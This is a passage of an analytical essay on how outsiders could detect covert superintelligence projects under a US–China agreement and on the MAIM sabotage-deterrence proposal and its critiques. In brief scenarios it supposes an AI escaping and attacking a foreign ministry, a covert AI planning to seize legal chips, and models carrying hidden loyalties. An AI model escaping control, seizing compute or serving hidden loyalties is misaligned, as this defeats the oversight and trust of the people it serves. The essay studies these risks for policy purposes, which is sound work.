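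Whistleblower proposals are meant to bring such information out without a spy. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the companies to provide anonymous ways to report dangers to regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect employees from retaliation for reporting serious AI dangers. With such protections, employees could expose a secret project at an American company, or a director who was giving its models a hidden loyalty. The protections would do little for an engineer in a foreign state laboratory, who would need a safe way to make contact and probably a way to get their whole family out of the country.

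Automated AI research weakens all of these methods, because fewer people need to know about the project. The effect can be large. If each insider has a chance *q* of talking in any year, the chance that at least one of *n* insiders talks within *t* years is

1 − (1 − q)^(n × t).

If *q* were 1 in 2,000, an invented figure, the chance that at least one insider talks would be about 63% with 1,000 insiders over two years, and about 1% with 50 insiders over six months. The real *q* may be even lower in a state that watches its scientists closely. Biopreparat and the military laboratories employed about 65,000 people at their height, yet Pasechnik did not defect until about 16 years after Biopreparat began. The formula also treats insiders as independent and equally likely to talk, but a builder who needs only 50 people can choose the most loyal ones.

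Mulligan accepts that intelligence from human sources loses value as fewer people have access to secrets, but argues that what remains could still be decisive. This seems more persuasive for learning what a project is for than for learning how close it is to completion. The engineers whom AI replaces would have known how well the models were performing. Ministers and generals decide what a project is for, and there were never many of them. As long as people still make that decision, someone will know the project's purpose, though an outsider may not be able to reach them in time.

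## The AI 2040 estimate of a covert project's chances

A source inside a secret project is useful only if the source talks before the project finishes. The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how often outsiders would learn of such a project in time. Its scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In one branch, a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam tries to build superintelligence despite the agreement. The AI Futures Project puts the covert project's chance of success at less than 10%.

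AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* mainly recommends a course of action, which the group calls Plan A. The group does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but it does predict what would happen if they did. The 10% forecast therefore assumes that the two governments signed an ambitious agreement in 2029 and that the United States enforced it well.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Companies publish their AI research but keep their model weights secret. The governments raise a shared limit on AI capability, pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches the best human experts, and spend several years making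 it safe before going further.

### How many chips a project could hide

According to Alexander, the group expects the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments would find most of the others through the chip companies' customer records.

Nobody has yet come close to locating as much of the world's AI compute as Plan A expects to. Epoch AI, working from public data, had located 46% of it by December 2026. Two governments that could demand company records and send inspectors would surely do much better, but some of those records are wrong. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the world total at the time, twice the share that Plan A expects to lose. Many of those chips belong to ordinary companies that might declare them if asked. But *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026)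 uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China.

The group's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China diverts chips competently, starting a year before the agreement. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so China could get 200,000 to 2.8 million of them.

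The covert project in the branch has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. Alexander's missing 1.5% would be 3 million, six times as many. The two figures are compatible if 1.5% is roughly the most China could hide and 0.25% is a more typical amount, but which one a watcher plans for matters a great deal.

### Why fewer chips mean slower progress

One baffled reader of the scenario asked why the covert project would take more than ten years to do one year's work. The agreement takes full effect in early 2030, and in the branch where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives in about 2031. Yet the covert project seems to need until about 2044.

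The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research, which is 200 times what the covert project has. The argument is based on the group's best guess, given in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), that a project with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long to get through the last stage, in which AI speeds up AI research. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times.

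The rule makes it possible to check the dates roughly. No single company would have all 100 million research chips. Suppose the leading one has 15 million, or 30 times as many as the covert project. Thirty is about one and a half factors of ten, so the slowdown is

6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14.

One year of the leader's work would then take the covert project 14 years, which matches the reader's dates. Using the ends of Larsen's interval gives a range of about 6 to 22 years. The 15 million is a guess chosen to fit the dates, so this shows only that they are consistent with the rule. The calculation also applies a guess about a tenfold gap to a larger one, which nobody has experience with.

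Chips also wear out. Another reader suggested that most would break after about five years, and did not remember the supplement addressing this. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, a rate made up for illustration, a project that began with 500,000 would have about 114,000 left after 14 years. It could buy replacements, but every purchase would give outsiders another chance to detect the project.

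### The race between finding and finishing

If outsiders have the same chance *h* of discovering the project in each year, the chance that they discover it within *t* years is

1 − (1 − h)^t.

If outsiders had a 30% chance of discovering a covert project each year, a rate invented for this example, a three-year project would have a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% chance of escaping notice. Outsiders would therefore find it about 66% of the time. They would find a six-month project only about 16% of the time, and a 14-year project about 99% of the time.

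The next table shows how much this depends on the number of hidden chips. It starts from 14 years for 500,000 chips and uses Larsen's rule to calculate the time for other numbers of chips. Both discovery rates are invented.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Years to finish | Found in time, at 10% a year | Found in time, at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 29 | 95% | over 99% |
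| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 | 77% | 99% |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 6 | 47% | 88% |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 3.5 | 31% | 71% |

Alexander says that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade. That is hard to reconcile with the rule, which gives about three and a half years if 500,000 chips need 14 years. A larger project should be easier to find, but the yearly chance of detecting it would have to be much higher than for a small one to make up for the shorter time available. To keep the chance of escape below 10% over three and a half years, outsiders would need a nearly 50% chance of detecting the project each year.

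There is very little evidence about the true discovery rate. Pasechnik defected about 16 years after Biopreparat began, which suggests a rate of around 6% a year. Reuters revealed the Shenzhen chip machine about six years into that effort, which suggests around 17%. Over 14 years, those rates give a 58% and a 93% chance of discovery. Both estimates are crude, because intelligence agencies may have known earlier than the public did and because the sample excludes projects that nobody ever discovered.

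The formula also treats each year as independent of the ones before, so it probably overstates the chance of discovery over several years. A spy service that has no source in a project this year is likely to have none next year either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the builder has left a weakness that gives outsiders a 60% chance of discovery each year, and a 50% chance that it has left none. The chance of discovery in the first year is still 30%. But after three years it is 47%, rather than the 66% the formula gives, and it never rises above 50%.

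The AI Futures Project expects detection to improve. In its scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data. One author thinks such lie detectors are about two-thirds likely if AI development pauses at the level of top experts. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a project in each of the first seven years and a 50% chance in each of the next three. They would find a ten-year project 94% of the time, but a three-year project only 27% of the time, since it would finish before the better methods arrived. The group still thinks discovery of a project this size is very likely without the new technology, but is less sure.

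Evidence of a secret project also has to convince people. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticising the plan, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence that an AI project was taking off might be the opinion of experts who are known for disagreeing. The supplement refers to "unambiguous evidence", but the United States could suspect a project for a long time without being able to prove it exists. A six-month delay between the first good evidence and a decision to act would give a one-year project half the time it needs, but would make little difference to a 14-year project.

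### How much of the estimate is judgement

Most of the inputs are judgements. The number of existing chips is fairly well known, although the 200 million is a forecast for 2029. The share that China could hide depends on assumptions about how competent each side would be. The slowdown is calculated with a model, but Larsen says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI methods are improving today. The chance of discovery is the input with the least evidence behind it.

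Larsen says that "many on our team had different intuitions" about covert projects during the writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain. He lists the subject among those that most need further research and thinks more effort could improve the analysis a lot. The figure of less than 10% is therefore best read as the group's opinion about a covert project that has few chips and is far from completion. It seems reasonable for that case, but is much less secure for a project that starts closer to completion.

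### Starting from stolen weights

A covert builder would save the most time by stealing a model that is already close to superintelligence. By the reader's dates, the covert project reaches AI that beats top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence about a year later. It therefore takes 13 of its 14 years to develop AI that, in the scenario, companies around the world have had since the mid-2030s. If the builder could steal the weights of one of those companies' models, it might have only about a year of work left. At a discovery rate of 30% a year, its chance of escaping notice would rise from under 1% over 14 years to 70% over one year.

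The same reader asked why the covert project would not start from the widely available AI and "finish the last mile". The AI Futures Project's reply discussed compute and leaked methods but did not mention weights. Plan A relies on physical security to protect them. According to Alexander, the data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves.

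Those precautions would be hard to keep up everywhere for ten years. Plan A lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so many sites would hold weights worth stealing. Some of these sites would be in China and belong to Chinese companies, so the Chinese government could take the weights from a building on its own territory. A model with 10 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit on a single large hard drive. Foreign inspectors would have to notice that drive leaving, even if the guards' employer was helping to remove it.

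Larsen acknowledges that the plan depends on the governments eventually agreeing on whether anyone can prevent weight theft. In the scenario, they become confident quickly and resume AI development in January 2030. He says the date isn't essential, because they could stay paused until they were confident. But a long pause gives any project that already has stolen weights more time to get ahead.

A builder can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the better model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee has a reason to stress this because it wants tougher measures against China, but if it is even partly right, a covert project could learn a good deal by posing as an ordinary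 customer. Plan A would monitor how customers use the models and make the models refuse some dangerous requests. Larsen says the group needs better ways to estimate how much a builder could gain despite these measures.

A project that stole model weights would still need chips to run them. The plan is to improve AI mostly by using more compute, and models built that way tend to need a lot of compute to run. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could run far fewer copies of a stolen model than its owner could, so it would do the remaining research more slowly. The one-year figure already includes this slowdown, because in the branch the project does that last year of work on its own hidden chips.

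### Falling compute needs

Plan A requires companies to publish their methods, so a covert project would get nearly all of them free. The group accepts this so that outsiders can check what companies are doing. In response, it proposes slowing research into methods and letting the number of legal chips grow, because methods spread to covert projects and chips do not. Publication is also meant to slow this research, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery it must give to its competitors.

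Readers doubted that this would be enough. One argued that the first company to use a new method would still gain from it. Another thought regulators would struggle to tell whether a foreign company's paper about user-friendliness concealed a real advance, and that regulators could at most halve the pace. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, reportedly agreed on a podcast that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation.

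The pace matters because better methods make up for missing chips. At the start of the agreement, all of the world's AI research together uses about 200 times as much compute as the covert project has. If methods became three times as efficient each year, which is the estimate Rahman uses for today, the project could match that entire effort, as it stood in 2029, after

ln 200 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.8 years.

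If methods improved by only 50% a year, as Rahman assumes they would under MIRI's proposed halt, the project would take about 13 years. If outsiders had a 30% chance of discovering it each year, they would do so before it finished 82% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. With a 10% chance each year, they would discover it 40% and 75% of the time. The calculation is rough, since some methods work only at large scale, but the agreement clearly provides much less time if it fails to slow research.

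A sudden breakthrough would be worse. By one common estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of one H100. Nobody knows how to get human-level thought from one chip, but if someone learned how, 500,000 hidden chips would be equivalent to a very large workforce. Alexander accepts that once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, agreements between governments that distrust each other become impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks the governments should finish the plan before then, within a few decades at most.

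One reader proposed letting only vetted researchers in the United States and China see new methods, to keep them from companies and smaller states. But as another reader replied, the American and Chinese governments would both learn of an extremely efficient method and could run it secretly, and they are the two governments best able to hide a large project.

### A project that is nearly finished when the agreement begins

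The estimate of less than 10% assumes that the agreement starts early, which in the scenario is about a year before AI can fully automate coding. One author has said that covert projects would be "much more worrying" if the agreement started after that point, when AI was already speeding up its own development.

This assumption already looks out of date. The group published the scenario in July 2026, but Lifland and colleagues forecast in November that AI might well outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, an agreement signed in 2029 would come too late to keep a covert project from getting such a model, and only the last of the 14 years might remain. The same agreement signed in 2027 might work much better, but governments would have very little time to negotiate it.

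The start of the agreement is a weak point. Alexander says that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. A government six months from superintelligence could sign, delay the first inspections for six months, and finish on chips that nobody had yet asked it to move. At a discovery rate of 30% a year, it would have an 84% chance of finishing undetected. The scenario reduces this risk by stopping AI development while the governments set up their checks, but until those checks were working, neither side could be sure that the other had stopped.

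Losing its chips would slow even an advanced project, if inspectors arrived in time. If the 14-fold slowdown is right, work that takes a leading company six months would take about seven years on 500,000 chips. So an agreement is most useful against a nearly finished project if it removes the compute first and settles the details of monitoring later.

### Whether cheating would pay anyway

The AI Futures Project concludes that a project with less than a 10% chance of success would not be worth starting. Under Parshall's condition for when cheating is worthwhile, a 10% chance deters a government only if it values success at less than nine times what it would lose by failing, and that loss might be small. If the project was too slow but nobody discovered it, the government would have lost only some chips and electricity.

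Being caught would do China more harm, because the agreement could collapse and the race would resume. *AI 2040* expects China to sign partly because it would otherwise lose that race, so the risk of restarting the race should deter China from cheating. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would expect to lose, given that it leads in many industries and was perhaps only eight months behind in AI. An *AI 2040* author replied that if China were catching up, it would have less reason to want an agreement, but the United States would have more.

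One reader argued instead that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing the agreement and running a covert project even if the project failed. The reader concluded that the scenario was much more likely than 10%. But the 10% is the chance that a covert project succeeds, and the objection is about how likely China is to start one. It is a good objection on that point, although China could slow America by signing the agreement without cheating. A covert project adds a small chance of winning outright and a larger chance of losing that benefit, so the case for one still depends on how likely discovery is and what happens afterwards.

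### The danger in the legal chips

Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that Plan A accumulates "dry tinder" because it lets the number of legal chips keep growing while stopping companies from using them for the most dangerous research. If the agreement failed, the chips' owners could quickly switch all of them to building superintelligence. Superintelligence could then be only months away, even if monitors had already found every hidden chip, because it could be built on chips whose locations were known.

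The plan's main safeguard is that each side could destroy the other's newer chips if the agreement broke down. New American data centres might go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. Larsen also takes seriously a version of the plan that would limit the number of chips instead of the methods, and says it would be easier to enforce.

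That version has a drawback, because a huge stock of legal chips makes a covert project unimportant by comparison while the agreement holds. One author argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner little advantage under Plan A, but might give a real one in a world that had stopped making chips. A reader thought the opposite. If a covert project secretly built a smarter AI than anyone else had, the AI could plan how to seize a few per cent of the legal chips and then run on them. Taking 2% of the 200 million legal chips would add 4 million to a project that had 500,000. There would be much less to take in a world with few chips and robots.

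Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different stages of a covert project. Plentiful legal chips protect against a project that is still far behind, but they make one that has nearly succeeded more dangerous. Anyone watching for covert projects under Plan A would therefore have to look for both hidden data centres and preparations to seize legal ones.

### Without an agreement

No such agreement exists today, and most of the reasons for the low estimate depend on one. Without it, nobody would have to declare chips, so the 98.5% figure would not apply. A government could run its project in large, visible data centres and would need to hide only what they were used for and how well the project was going.

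A government would also have far more compute than the covert project. Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it kept that share in the scenario's 2029, it would have 20 million H100-equivalents, 40 times as many as the covert project. By Larsen's rule, a single project using all of them would go about 18 times as fast and finish 14 years of work in under ten months. If outsiders had a 30% chance per year of discovering how close the project was to completion, their chance of discovering it in that time would be about 25%.

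Even that rate is probably too high. Under Plan A, a single undeclared data centre is proof of cheating, so one good photograph might be enough. Without an agreement, a new data centre proves nothing, so outsiders would need evidence from inside the project about what its models could do. Even if they got it, it would not show that anyone had broken a promise, and they would have a few months at most to decide how to respond.

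## The proposal to deter by threat of sabotage

A government that discovered a rival's nearly finished superintelligence might have only months to decide whether to try to stop it. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that governments would try, and on that basis proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would let its rivals know that it would sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, in the hope that none of them would make one.

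The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a government threatens to act while its rival is still building an AI, rather than in response to an attack that has already happened, so it has to rely on a warning that may be wrong.

### Why a rival would resort to sabotage

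Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to bring a military lead, which might include missile defences or cyberattacks that made rivals' nuclear forces useless. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises would not help, since an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A recursion could also leave nobody in control of the result, so even the builder's allies would have reason to worry.

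The sabotage would probably start covertly. Once spies had found out what a project depended on, insiders or hackers could tamper with its training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, a state might openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb the site as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because they expect states to behave this way whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja say leading AI projects are easy targets because they need huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, and because most AI companies have lax security.

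*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work during the Second World War. The warning the Allies acted on was badly wrong, because the German programme had hardly begun. They were already at war with Germany, so one more attack could hardly make relations worse, but a government at peace with a nuclear-armed rival would risk much more by acting on a mistaken warning.

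Some critics doubt that governments would take the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would be very unlikely to go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether either the United States or China could get far enough ahead, since they seem to be only months apart. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a state has much less to fear from a rival's superintelligence if its own AI is nearly as good.

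Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it even when much less is at stake. Officials also seem to be taking the danger more seriously. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called AI that helps to build better AI "imminent", according to Lin (2026), in *Fortune*'s *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*. That makes the objection about science fiction less convincing, though giving a speech is a much smaller step than deciding to attack.

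### What the saboteur would have to see

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely answers customers' questions. They would start with espionage and then use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another's unarmed planes photograph their territory. Eventually, an AI inspector might examine a project on site and report only whether it was breaking the rules.

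Hendrycks and Khoja propose a recursion as the red line that would justify sabotage. This is a sensible choice because a recursion might be the last stage before superintelligence, but it is very hard to see from outside. A laboratory where AI does all the research could have the same chips, cooling and power lines as one where people still choose the experiments. METR could not be sure how much AI was speeding up the work at Anthropic, even from inside the company.

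Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a country notices when its power grid fails, whereas two sides that agreed on an exact line for a recursion could still disagree about whether anyone had crossed it.

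### Arnold's objections about observation

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks the proposal depends on observation that neither side can manage, and he gives four reasons in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

Chips, compute and data centres are the easiest things to observe, but they are poor proxies for progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The opposite mistake would be to miss a powerful new model design because it required no new buildings.

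Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that frightened governments might attack on bad evidence even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But this doesn't make the evidence better, and a government that has publicly promised to attack may find it harder to ignore a doubtful warning.

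Progress may also be too fast to observe. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Espionage and inspections would be far too slow to detect this. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if recursion turned out to be faster. Months would be enough time to carry out an attack, but might not be enough to also discover the recursion and convince a government to act. More projects that were never going to produce a superintelligence would cross an earlier red line.

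The work is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing leading models, some with several sites. He thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States, because American security is weak and Chinese companies have close ties to their government. If so, the United States would be less well informed than China and more likely to act on a false alarm. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted inspection could help in the far future, when AI development may be less centralised, but Arnold objects that the tools do not exist yet. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading projects still need enormous data centres. This is a good answer for now, but it will become weaker if training runs can be split among hundreds of medium-sized sites.

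Arnold's last objection is that spying can itself cause a crisis, as botched missions nearly did during the Cold War. A spy who gets close enough to measure a model's abilities may also be able to steal the model, and the victim can't tell which the spy intends to do. Each side would also have reason to spread false information that made its own AI look less advanced.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that agencies will spy on AI projects in any case, which is surely true, and that inspections could later supplement espionage. Neither point shows that the spying would be harmless. A theft could also bring a covert project close to completion, which is the kind of surprise the espionage is meant to prevent.

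### The RAND critique

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticised MAIM soon after it appeared. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They do not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

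The point about targets applies most strongly to bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely mainly on quieter methods, and argue that powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for AI chips for months or years. However, blocking new chips does little against a project that already has enough of them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether sabotage could deny a rival its progress. A spoiled training run delays the builder, who can then repair the damage and start again with better security.

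Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argue that a threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In Parshall's condition for when cheating is worthwhile, this amounts to a penalty of zero, so a builder will always try. A builder that finishes first may even be able to prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry.

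Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might continue despite the threat, but think it would still be useful. The builder would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow the project down. If it rejected negotiations and kept fortifying its sites after several milder warnings, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

That conclusion seems too strong. An innocent builder who expects sabotage has the same reason to fortify its data centres as a guilty one. Fortification would be good evidence of hostility only if innocent builders rarely did it, and a policy of sabotaging suspicious projects would make it more common among them.

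The RAND critics most fear that each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate even after being hit, so neither gained much by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja consider most such comparisons unhelpful because MAIM is meant to work by prevention rather than retaliation. But the difference matters a great deal when a warning comes in, because a leader who could still retaliate after a nuclear attack had time to see whether an alarm was false, while one who waits to see whether a rival really has a superintelligence may lose the ability to respond.

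### How certain a government would have to be

A simple calculation shows how uncertain a warning can be and still seem to justify an attack. Let *p* be the probability that a rival has a hostile project near completion. Let *C* be the cost of attacking if there is no such project, and *L* the cost of failing to stop a real one. If an attack would certainly stop the project, the expected cost of attacking is (1 − p) × C and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × L. Attacking looks better when

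p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + L).

This leaves out any retaliation for attacking a real project, on the assumption that it would be small compared with *L*.

If a government thinks that missing a real project would be four times as bad as attacking an innocent one, its threshold for attacking is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%. In the earlier example of an unexplained order for cooling equipment, the chance of a hostile project near completion was about 3.4%, so this government would not attack.

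Now suppose the government believes that a rival's superintelligence would end its country's independence, and counts that as 99 times as bad as attacking an innocent project. The threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%, and the same order for cooling equipment now seems to justify an attack, even though in about 97 cases out of 100 the government would be attacking a country that had no such project.

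A still more frightened government would not need a warning. If *L* were 999 times *C*, the threshold would be 0.1%. That is below the 0.25% chance of a hostile project near completion that the same example assumed before anyone noticed the order. No intelligence service can reliably tell 0.05% from 0.5%, so the decision would depend almost entirely on how frightened the government was.

The harm from a mistaken attack matters just as much. If bombing a data centre could start a nuclear war, *C* might be as large as *L*, which would raise the threshold to 50%. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that some governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid an existential threat to their sovereignty. If mistaken covert sabotage would do a twentieth as much harm as a mistaken bombing, the government with the 20% threshold for bombing has a threshold of about 1.2% for tampering with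 a training run. The 3.4% warning would then be enough to justify sabotage. Governments that followed this rule would often sabotage innocent projects, and the victims would not always know who had done it or why.

Doubts about whether an attack would work instead raise the threshold for attacking. If an attack has a probability *s* of stopping the project, the threshold becomes C ÷ (C + s × L). With *L* at 99 times *C* and a 20% chance of success, that is 1 ÷ (1 + 19.8) ≈ 4.8%, so the government should not attack on the 3.4% warning after all. If MIRI and the RAND critics are right that sabotage often fails, that is another reason not to attack.

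### Why both sides would strike earlier and hide more

A government that knows its rival will attack on a 1% suspicion has to expect an attack even if its own data centres are harmless. It could then apply the same rule to the suspicion that its rival is about to strike, and strike first. Arnold describes this spiral as each side reasoning that "If they attack, we lose. Therefore, we must attack them first", and it can happen even if nobody is building a superintelligence.

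Sabotage works only before the project is finished, so a government that cannot tell how close the project is to completion has a reason to act early, when its evidence is weakest. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models.

Hiding data centres can make an attack on them more likely, even though it makes them harder to hit and looks safer than striking first. Suppose the government with the 0.1% threshold searches for a covert project and finds nothing. If the search would have caught 90% of real projects, the chance of a hostile one near completion falls from 0.25% to about 0.03%, and the government stands down. But if its rival has hidden all its data centres, including the innocent ones, so well that the search would have caught only 30%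 of real projects, the chance falls only to about 0.18%, which is still above the threshold.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM has this problem. It would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering and make their societies more resilient. That resilience includes hiding, dispersing and fortifying AI sites so that a first strike cannot destroy them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A country that could survive a rival's advance would have less to fear from failing to detect it, which lowers *L* and raises the threshold. But a watcher would also expect a covert project to hide and scatter its data centres, so Mazarr's plan would probably weaken the intelligence gathering it depends on.

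Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country gains total control. In that case, *L* for any one project is much smaller than MAIM assumes. Nobody knows whether he is right, and the acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes a gradual arrival somewhat harder to count on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects were so well protected that covert sabotage stopped working, missile strikes would be the only threat states had left, which would be dangerously unstable.

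Reducing *L* without hiding anything may be safer. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how a leading country could convince others that it would not use powerful AI against them. The country could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models follow. Rivals would want proof that the rules were real, but they could not see a model's hidden loyalties from outside.

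### Waiting, asking and demanding access

The decision rule compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can usually wait and look for better evidence. Suppose it could investigate for a month, and that this would clear 80% of innocent suspects and no guilty ones. Let *r* be the chance that a real project finishes during that month. Waiting is better than attacking immediately when

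(1 − p) × 0.8 × C > p × r × L.

With *p* at 3.4% and *L* at 99 times *C*, the left side is about 0.77 times *C*. If *r* is 10%, the right side is about 0.34 times *C*, so even this very frightened government should wait. It should attack immediately only if *r* is above about 23%. Arnold's objection about speed is therefore the most serious of the four, because very fast progress would leave no time to check first.

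One way to use the month is to ask the rival state about its project. Lin reports that in her speech of 5 December at the Doha Forum in Qatar, Metreweli called for Britain and China to agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation" and on keeping humans in control of AI. The official text, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, also mentions the value of "quiet channels" to adversaries and says that hostile acts short of war make it hard to know when to act and how to respond. Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) notes that she announced no agreement with Beijing.

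A hotline would be most useful after an accident. If a state's AI escaped and attacked a foreign ministry, the state could call at once, explain that nobody had ordered the attack, and say which machines it was shutting down. The victim could check some of this, such as whether the attack stopped. Regular reports of smaller incidents would also help, because officials would already know what a genuine accident looked like and whom to call.

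A hotline is much less useful for finding out whether a secret project exists. Innocent and guilty governments would both deny having one, so a denial alone should not change the estimated probability that the project exists. A caller would do better to ask about something specific and checkable, such as who owns a particular building and why it needs so much cooling. Even a lie would then be informative, as the Soviet salt-grinding story was.

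A government can also confront its rival privately with what it knows. Britain and the United States did this in May 1990, when they protested to Gorbachev about Soviet germ weapons, and the first inspectors arrived eight months later. A project near superintelligence might be complete sooner than that. A detailed accusation can also expose its source, which would endanger an engineer still working in a secret AI laboratory. Pasechnik, the source in the Soviet case, was already safe in Britain.

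The rival's response to a demand for access can be better evidence than anything it says. Suppose there is a 27% chance that it has a covert project, and that 60% of innocent governments would let inspectors in, compared with 10% of guilty ones. These figures are again invented. A refusal raises the probability to

(0.27 × 0.9) ÷ (0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.4) ≈ 45%,

and an agreement lowers it to about 6% before the inspectors have seen anything.

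But an innocent government might refuse a demand backed by a threat of sabotage. It might fear that inspectors would steal its models or choose targets for a later attack, or it might want to hide how weak its programme is, as Saddam Hussein did with Iraq's weapons. If only 20% of innocent governments agreed, a refusal would raise the probability from 27% to 29%. The threat that Hendrycks and colleagues want to use as leverage could therefore make refusals almost useless as evidence, unless the government making the demand can show that admitting inspectors is safe.

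## Inspection by agreement: what inspectors could and could not certify

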